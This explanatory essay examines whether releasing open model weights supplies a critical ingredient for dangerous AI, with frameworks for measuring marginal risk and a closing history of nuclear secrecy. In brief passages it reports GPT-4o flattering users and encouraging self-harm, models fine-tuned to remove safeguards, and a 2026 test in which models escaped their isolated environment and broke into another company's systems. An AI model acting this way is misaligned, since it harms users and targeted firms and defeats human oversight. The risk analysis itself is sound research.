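# Whether Releasing Model Weights Is a Critical Step Toward Dangerous AI, and How Critical Ingredients Could Be Identified in Advance

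## What model weights are and why their release is disputed

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, which determine what it does. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of them, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers offer closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers use the models only through a service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

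In 2023 and 2024, researchers, companies and officials disagreed about whether publishing the weights of models as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 would supply a critical ingredient for more dangerous AI. An ingredient is anything that goes into building or using a capability, such as weights, computing power, data, algorithms, skill or physical materials. It is critical if the effort would fail or succeed much later without it because no substitute is available. The judgement was hard because nobody can take back published weights, so people had to decide how much a release mattered before seeing its effects.

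### How a model comes to have weights

A developer begins with data, an algorithm and computing power, or compute for short. The algorithm sets up a network of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the prediction is off, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It does this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

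Training a model with more compute reduces its error, and the relation is regular enough to forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the compute, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), c is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. OpenAI fitted this curve to smaller models, trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI acknowledged that it was harder to forecast which abilities would come with the lower loss.

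The next stage is post-training, which is any further training of an already trained model, for instance to make it follow instructions or reason at length. Fine-tuning is post-training on a small set of examples. In reinforcement learning, another method, the developer rewards outputs that people rate highly or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that a computer confirms are correct. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, and doesn't require access to the other model's weights.

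The decision about what to publish depends partly on how much of a model's final ability is already in the base model. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training with human feedback. But Bengio and colleagues report that gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

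GPT-4, released in March 2023, became the standard comparison in the dispute. It scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, for about a year, while the median leader since then has lasted about seven weeks. "GPT-4-class" means roughly as capable as the March 2023 version. Models at that level are no longer at the frontier, which means the most capable models at a given date. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* gives the model a score of 122, against a current best of 173, and ranks it 187th of 248 models.

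### What a download hands over

On 17 March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a model called Grok-1. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the release included the model's 314 billion weights and its architecture, under a licence that lets people use both freely. Grok-1 was a raw base model, with no fine-tuning for dialogue. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024) that the file was 318 gigabytes and that the model probably needed 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. xAI disclosed nothing about the training data except that it was a large amount of text.

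A typical release of model weights lets the recipient run the model, copy it and train it further. The developer must also disclose the architecture, since nobody can run the weights without knowing how they connect, but keeps the training data, the full training code and the chips. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) therefore reserves "open source" for releases that also include data and code, such as the OLMo models Lambert helped to build, and calls the rest "open weights". Many open-weight models also carry licences that restrict their use, though courts have considered few of these terms.

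Further training is the most disputed use of released weights, and it is inexpensive. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned large models by freezing the original table of weights W₀ and learning a small correction BA, so that the new table is W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is very small. A 12,288 by 12,288 table, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers; with r = 4, B and A together hold 98,304. For all of GPT-3, the method shrank the file needed for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the results matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning. But the correction is useless without the 350-gigabyte original, which an open release provides.

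### Why nobody can recall a release

With a closed model, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can screen requests and answers, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts, and withdraw or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After the closed model GPT-4o was updated in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users, but people who have already downloaded the model still have theirs. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points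 out that a developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and that a malicious user has every reason not to.

The developer can no longer monitor how the model is used once it runs on someone else's machine. Filters are separate programs around the model, so the user can leave them out. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights survive the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only aim to make the work tedious.

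Closed models can also be misused. Users trick them into giving forbidden answers, and their weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in March 2023. Releasing weights also has benefits, even though the developer loses control of the model. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, speakers of a small language can adapt a model to their language when no large firm would, and outside researchers can examine the model. Lambert lists other reasons people support release, including commercial interest and the fear that a few companies will control the technology.

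### RAND's argument for singling out weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies could prevent thieves from copying their models. Its explanation of why it focuses on weights is the first statement of the case for treating them as critical. A 2023 interim version already contained this explanation, as VentureBeat reported in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

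RAND argued that a model's weights are the product of all the difficult and costly earlier work on data, algorithms, and compute. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights can skip that work and needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

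RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to guard than a model's architecture. Weights fill terabytes, and few employees need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it. This reason concerns what a company can protect, which is a separate matter from what an adversary most needs. RAND did not consider models whose weights are not worth securing, and it said that assessing which models pose a large-scale risk is a nascent field.

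The argument from cost also weakens with time. In a later report, RAND counted algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI and noted that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. On that trend, a rival who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute to reach the same performance, so older weights save their new owner less.

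### The exchange on LessWrong

Soon after the Grok-1 release, a user named D0TheMath asked on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, whether releasing weights hastens artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. D0TheMath doubted it, because companies like Meta had published finished networks without, as far as D0TheMath knew, revealing any interesting new ideas about architecture or training. On this view, the releases should not have changed the date of AGI at all.

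One commenter agreed about Llama and Grok, and thought indirect effects, such as excitement that draws in investment, were possible but small. Others thought the finished network could be enough. If existing models are already close to AGI, the missing piece may be scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work in many steps. Free weights would let far more people experiment with scaffolding cheaply. The commenter who described this view hesitantly attributed it to Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, rather than presenting it as their own.

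Experimenters can also build scaffolding around a closed model through the developer's paid service, so having the weights would make this work cheaper and less restricted but isn't essential. Later progress also counts against the strong form of the view. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, which Epoch AI lists as about five minutes for GPT-4 and over 17 hours for the best model. Developers achieved that increase by training new models rather than by improving the software around GPT-4.

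Another participant argued from the history of open-source software that once a component is free and standard, people build on it, and the field advances even if the component was never the best of its kind. The example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were released in August 2022. Hobbyists and researchers then developed tools for steering its images, keeping characters consistent and merging models. A sceptic accepted the pattern but questioned the size of the effect for language models, replying that merging had achieved next to nothing and that the useful work on agents would have happened anyway through paid services. The argument about progress depends largely on the size of this effect, and nobody in the thread had a measurement to settle it. They also couldn't yet point to what people had built on open GPT-4-class weights, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out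 only in July 2024.

A commenter in the thread repeated a false claim that Stable Diffusion had led to LoRA. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published LoRA in June 2021, fourteen months before Stable Diffusion was released. They designed it with language models in mind and tested it on RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The weaker claim that Stable Diffusion's users adopted LoRA and refined how it was used is true. The example still gives the argument some support, because anyone could download the first three of those model families. Open weights were useful to LoRA's inventors, though Microsoft hardly depended on them because it had private access to GPT-3.

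Some participants thought that releasing weights might help safety research more than capabilities research. Making models more capable depends largely on finding better ways to train them, while much safety research involves checking the properties of finished models, which a release supplies.

Several others thought no single release mattered much, but worried that a developer committed to openness as a principle might keep publishing weights after models had become dangerous. They thought any plan for preventing an AI takeover would fail if someone ran the same model without the precautions. One of them wanted every company that publishes near-frontier weights to say in advance at what point it would stop, and by what criteria. This would work only if someone could recognise that point before reaching it.

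### Two separate questions

The thread conflated two questions that can have different answers: whether released weights are an ingredient for building more advanced AI, and whether they are an ingredient for doing harm with existing AI.

A leading laboratory already has weights at least as good as most of those it could download. It might lack a method, but it could learn little about that from a finished network. A smaller developer that could never have paid for the training run gains a great deal, but whether this advances the frontier depends on what such developers then discover. A would-be attacker doesn't need to discover anything. The attacker gains a capable model that does not refuse and that nobody monitors. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the difference between this help and what is already available from search engines, textbooks and other models. Whether an effect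 of release counts as good or bad can also depend on which question is being asked. Seger and colleagues discuss misuse among the risks of open release and faster progress among its benefits, while writers on LessWrong feared faster progress.

Harms also differ in what else the attacker needs. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expects criminals with open-weight models to cause billions of dollars in damage by hacking, after which governments would step in. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but takes some comfort from the incompetence of those who have tried it, since the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. That comfort depends on models being unable to make up for the incompetence. If attackers have lacked practical skill, weights would be critical only if they supplied that skill rather than just facts.

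## What makes an ingredient critical and how it can be measured

### Four meanings of "critical"

People who call model weights critical may mean any of four things. An ingredient is necessary if nobody can succeed without it. Being necessary means little by itself, because running a model also requires electricity, which anyone can buy. An ingredient is scarce if people who lack it have no cheap substitute. It is time-setting if everything else would be ready sooner, so the whole effort has to wait for it. Finally, it is sufficient given the rest if someone who already has everything else succeeds once they get it.

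An ingredient can be necessary without determining how soon a group succeeds. Suppose a group needs a capable model, which it could get in a year, and laboratory training, which takes five years. If it pursues both at once, it will be ready in five years, and giving it the model today would not make it ready sooner. If the training took only three months, giving it the model today would make it ready nine months sooner.

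Whether an ingredient is critical also depends on how narrowly people define it. If anyone can download four equally good models, no single one is scarce, and withholding it would stop nobody. Yet an attacker who could get none of them might fail. Access to some capable open-weight model can therefore be critical even when no particular release is, which is one reason people can disagree about a release while agreeing on the facts.

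An actor's existing resources matter just as much. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington policy institute, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are resources such as expertise, money, equipment and materials. Every actor starts with some rungs, and an AI model can add others. A model that explains uranium enrichment supplies no centrifuges, so it does little for a novice but may help a state that already has the industry. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore wants testers to specify in advance which actor they have in mind by describing its technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

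### A worked example

Suppose a harmful project succeeds only if the people behind it have a good enough model, enough money and enough laboratory skill, and avoid detection. If these four conditions are independent, meaning that meeting some of them doesn't change the chance of meeting the others, the project's chance of success is the product of the four chances.

| Situation | Model | Money | Skill | Secrecy | Chance of success |
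|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| After release | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Before release, skill rarer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| After release, skill rarer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| After release, model also teaches skill | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Releasing the weights raises the chance of having a good enough model from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance of success from 0.005 to 0.02. With a hundred attempts a year, successes would rise from one every two years to two a year. If laboratory skill is ten times rarer, the release still multiplies the chance of success by four, but the gain shrinks from 0.015 to 0.0015. The same number of attempts would then bring one success every five years instead of one every twenty.

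The ratio depends only on how much the release improves access to a model. The gain also depends on the other three chances, because it equals the improvement in access times their product: 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.015. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, like the gain, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

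The ranking of the ingredients can also change. Before the release, making skill certain would multiply the chance of success by ten, and making a model certain would multiply it by five, so skill is the tighter bottleneck. If a training course raised skill to 0.5, making it certain would only double the chance of success, and the model would become the tightest bottleneck even though its own probability had not changed.

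In practice, the ingredients are often not independent. A model that answers a beginner's questions at the bench may also supply some of the missing skill. If it raises the chance of having the skill from 0.1 to 0.3, the release multiplies the chance of success by twelve. Dependence can also reduce the effect of a release. If everyone with the laboratory skill already has a good enough model, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 before the release and does not change afterward, because the people who gain a model from it lack the skill.

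*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary users don't need to know how to strip a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the result. A risk estimate that multiplies by the chance that each attacker has this skill would therefore be too low.

Researchers have begun to make such calculations with real estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert opinion, so that it can then work out how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for crimes such as ransomware attacks on small firms. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on others,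 so the calculation doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent. The method is less suited to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no version without AI to use as a baseline.

### How much time withholding buys

Critical ingredients can also differ in how much delay their absence causes. If a developer withholds a model's weights, people who want to use them wait only until the best substitute is available. That could be another company's open-weight model, a stolen copy, or a closed model whose safeguards they have learned to bypass. Withholding a model in January delays them by nine months at most if a competitor publishes an equal one in October, and not at all if an equal one is already available.

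For frontier models, the lag between closed and open-weight models, which Casper and colleagues put at six to twelve months, gives a first estimate of this delay. But that lag reflects a world where many developers publish their weights and others build on them. If several developers withheld their models, each substitute might take longer to appear, and the joint delay could be much longer than any one company's decision would suggest. The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Nine months might be long enough to fix a known software flaw but far too short to stockpile a new vaccine.

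### The marginal-risk framework

The standard method for judging a release's effect on misuse comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted the six-step method from threat modelling in computer security and tried it on two kinds of misuse, with opposite results.

| Step | Finding flaws in software automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
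|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already serve this purpose; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
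| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools | Online platforms can remove known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with an open model | Users can tailor open models to a specific person, and non-experts can then use them; victims have already suffered harm |
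| 5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread; action against tailored versions is feasible |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools, and better models do not greatly favour attackers | Models already in circulation will remain open to misuse, whatever safeguards later ones have |

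Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk from automated flaw-finding but considerable risk from sexual images. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that the gaps did not make these studies wrong, but that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society.

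The sixth step has proved useful in the cybersecurity case because it records which assumptions must stay true for the conclusion to hold. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in a security test had escaped their isolated environment, exploited an unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. After this incident, nobody should reuse the 2024 conclusion without checking whether better models now favour attackers, although the incident doesn't measure how much risk open weights add.

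Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it covers only risks someone has already thought of.

### When small increases add up

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. One is the world before modern AI systems, such as a world with only 2023 technology, and the other is the world including the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies use these baselines inconsistently.

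If ten releases in a row each raise risk by 10% over its previous level, risk grows to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level. A developer who compares the tenth model with the original baseline will find this full increase, but one who compares each model only with its predecessor will find just 10% each time.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call the comparison with earlier open-weight releases a slippery slope, warning that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. Their objection is strongest for open weights, because a company can withdraw a closed baseline model, but an open-weight model whose release it helped justify stays in circulation. An online post titled *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the whole idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous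 systems because others are building them.

Companies reason this way about one another. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Williams and colleagues argue that total risk can rise even when the two models are equally capable, because more users may mean more accidents and someone may do more harm with both models than with either alone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

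The usual answer is to track absolute risk alongside marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accepts that marginal risk helps keep restrictions proportionate, but recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Both it and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warn that total risk could otherwise rise unnoticed. Absolute risk is harder to estimate, though, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

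The figure of 2.6 also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders cut the remaining risk by a tenth after every release, ten releases would leave it about 10% lower than at the start. A series of marginal comparisons cannot show whether defenders are keeping pace if the baseline changes each time.

### Ways of judging in advance

Researchers have six main ways to estimate an ingredient's importance before its effects are visible. One is ablation, which means removing the ingredient and seeing how much the result suffers. For example, a developer can leave a subject out of a model's training data and test what the model can no longer do. This gives direct evidence about the model, but it can mislead about the world outside. If either of two ingredients can replace the other, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant, even though removing both would make the result fail. A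 person can also give the model the missing information later through a search tool. Ablation is slow, too. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filtering did not work. They add that no theory yet predicts which abilities will emerge from which data.

An uplift study instead compares how well people do a task with and without a model, to measure how much the model helps. The result depends heavily on the task. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 10% would have succeeded with only the internet, this means about 34% would succeed with the model.) That written task measured knowledge. A laboratory trial with 153 participants came closer to measuring skill, and it found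 that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove the effect is zero, because a small trial can miss a real one. Raman and colleagues suggest developers might check whether the upper end of the plausible range, not just the average, stays below the danger threshold. Trial participants are also volunteers working for a limited time, whereas a determined attacker may have years.

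Researchers can test whether a secret matters by giving capable outsiders only public material and asking them to reproduce the result. If the outsiders succeed, people of their ability did not need the withheld information. A failure is harder to interpret, since they may have lacked time, money or luck. The test also provides little evidence about people with less training, and a successful design on paper may still be far from a working object.

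In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer trains a model to be as dangerous as possible and then tests it before release, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This suits open-weight models better than testing only the version to be released, because recipients can make the same changes. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests can only set a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Worst-case fine-tuning does not set a firm upper bound either, since someone with better data or a later technique may make the same weights more dangerous. According to Zhang, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

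Researchers can estimate how soon a substitute will arrive by measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models. They can do this with public test scores, without running dangerous experiments. However, those scores may not track the abilities that matter for a particular harm, and past lags can't be used to predict whether the next developer will release its weights.

The easiest method is to ask experts for a list of critical ingredients. Experts can cover steps that nobody could safely test, and they may know of practical difficulties that have never been published. But they can also share the same blind spots, or accept figures they are given too readily. To check for the second problem, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asked a cybersecurity expert to estimate twelve probabilities after falsifying three of the figures it sent him along with the reasons for them.

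Most of these methods concern misuse, but two readers of a LessWrong post tried a rougher measure of whether releasing weights speeds up AI research. They looked at summaries of about twenty papers that cited Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and judged that about seven helped safety more than capabilities, five did the reverse, and eight favoured neither. A sample this small can suggest the direction of the effect but is not enough to estimate its size.

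### Disclose, repair, then release

That post, *Thoughts on open source AI*, proposes a way to use such tests. The approach comes from cryptography, where a researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the affected parties and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used method for making short fingerprints of data, it gave people 90 days to stop using it.

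Under the proposal, evaluators would look for serious new harms that a model could enable if anyone could download it. They would have everything its future users would have, including fine-tuning, outside software and access to the best closed model. The developer would disclose what they found and help others repair the weaknesses, and could release the model once society could withstand it. For instance, if the model could write convincing fraudulent emails, a reliable free detector would have to exist before release. If it could guide a layperson in making a new pathogen, the government might force DNA suppliers that don't screen their orders to start screening, or shut them down.

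Unlike a cryptographer, the developer could not set a deadline. The release would wait until the repair was finished, even if that took ten years, and would never happen if no repair was possible. The author thought Llama 2 could be released immediately, since it probably enabled no significant new harm. The plan thus permits release only when the danger is small or society can deal with it. It leaves open who would carry out the evaluation and who would certify the repairs.

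The author endorses the argument only about 50%, mainly because evaluators might miss something. A released model would have millions of users, far more than it had evaluators. It might also be harmless when combined with the best closed model available at release, but dangerous when combined with the next one a few months later. In the worked example, if a new tool raises laboratory skill from 0.1 to 0.5 after the release, the chance of success rises from 0.02 to 0.1, even though the weights haven't changed. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever tools or training methods change, but retesting cannot bring back a model that people have already downloaded.

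Commenters raised the same worry about better fine-tuning and scaffolding. One put the chance of a sudden jump of this kind at perhaps 1–5%, and another replied that evaluators now had enough experience of such gains to leave a margin for them. Raman and colleagues also favour a margin, and suggest that the limit for open-weight models might be halfway to human expert level. A margin can allow for gradual, familiar improvement, but it offers less protection against a tool that supplies an ingredient the evaluators had assumed would stay scarce.

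Others doubted that the plan could work. They argued that evaluators could hardly rule out every new harm when users may add any tool they like, and that small developers could not afford to try. The companies that had to make the repairs would also gain nothing by hurrying, a problem the author acknowledged and proposed to address with fines. One commenter instead expected people eager to release a model to propose an unrealistic plan for protecting society, argue that four years was surely enough to build the biodefences, and push for release after four years even though the defences were not in place.

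The recent release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 followed a similar sequence. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Wider access through a paid service came next, and the weights followed only after safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. This account comes partly from the model's developer, Z.AI, whose staff helped write the framework. The condition for releasing the weights was also looser than the one in the LessWrong post, which would have required someone to certify that society was ready for the model.

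## Nuclear secrecy: the graphite measurement and the Nth Country Experiment

In 1939 and 1940, a small group of physicists tried to work out which findings about uranium an enemy would need for a bomb, and to keep those findings out of the journals. They had to decide before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory studied a related question by asking three young physicists to design a bomb using only public sources.

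### What a chain reaction needs

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split and release energy. Scientists discovered this process, called fission, in December 1938. If the split also releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. One neutron per fission is not enough, because some neutrons escape and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so at least 40% of them must cause another fission to sustain the chain reaction.

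Physicists use k for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. A thousand neutrons dwindle to about seven after a thousand generations if k is 0.995, but grow to about 147,000 if k is 1.005. A slight impurity in the materials can therefore keep a reactor from working.

The new neutrons move fast, but slow neutrons split uranium much more readily. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, but little of it existed. Carbon was easy to get as graphite, but in 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons it absorbed.

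### Szilard's campaign against publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He applied for a patent the next year. He explained in his *Reminiscences* (1968) that he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because this was the only way to keep it secret.

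In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

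Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something unproven, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

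In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was likely to attempt the same experiments. Szilard told him that a cable would follow if the physicists in New York agreed on secrecy. None had come by March, when Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to delay the group's papers, but now thought there was no secret left. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

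On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed to take part, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep the important results secret.

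The French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his group seriously doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an agreement. If others published first, the group might lose funding for its work on nuclear power. An American press release had also wrongly suggested that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French discovery. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission.

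That estimate was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier than it was, but it convinced many physicists that one was possible. George Thomson warned the British government, while Georg Joos, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth alerted the German authorities. Weart concludes that the publication set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The French had expected nuclear power to arrive long before nuclear weapons. Weart thinks they were right about the only kind of bomb then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. But they judged the danger from an incomplete list of possible ingredients. Nobody had seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily, or discovered plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb.

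### How American physicists came to censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. Szilard held back his paper concluding that a reactor would probably work. He also asked a government uranium committee to act on secrecy, but an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

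In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, who had decided in favour of publication a year earlier, then asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did.

A few weeks later, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not seen its connection to the fission problem, so a scheme that relied on authors to recognise their own dangerous results would not have stopped its publication.

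After protests over the letter, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

Weart lists nine discoveries on the way to the bomb. Scientists had published five of them by the spring of 1939, including fission and the release of neutrons, and kept the other four secret. Of those four, historians have argued most about the effect of the carbon measurement.

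### Why Germany gave up on graphite

Physicists express the chance that a nucleus captures a neutron as an area called the capture cross-section. A larger area means more lost neutrons. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German uranium programme, estimated carbon's cross-section at 3 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres). His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor could work only if the cross-section was at most 7.8 millibarns.

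In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the best graphite they could get, made by the German company Siemens. They built a sphere of it 110 centimetres across, put a neutron source at the centre and measured how the number of neutrons fell with distance. This gave them the diffusion length L, a measure of how far neutrons travel before capture. They then used the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

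where σₐ is the capture cross-section, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and σₛ is the scattering cross-section, which expresses the chance that a neutron bounces off a nucleus.

The result was 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for 1.7. That left 7.5, give or take 1, for carbon itself. This range included Höcker's limit, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable. The German programme concentrated on heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

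After the war, Heisenberg blamed Bothe's experiment, saying that air between the blocks had absorbed neutrons. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tested this explanation with a modern simulation. Even 1% air would have more than doubled the cross-section, and Bothe's data show no such effect. They found instead that Bothe had used 4 barns for the scattering cross-section (σₛ), when the correct figure is about 4.9. Fermi and Heisenberg had relied on the same faulty measurement from the 1930s. Capture is calculated with σₛ in the denominator, so a value that is too low makes capture look too high.

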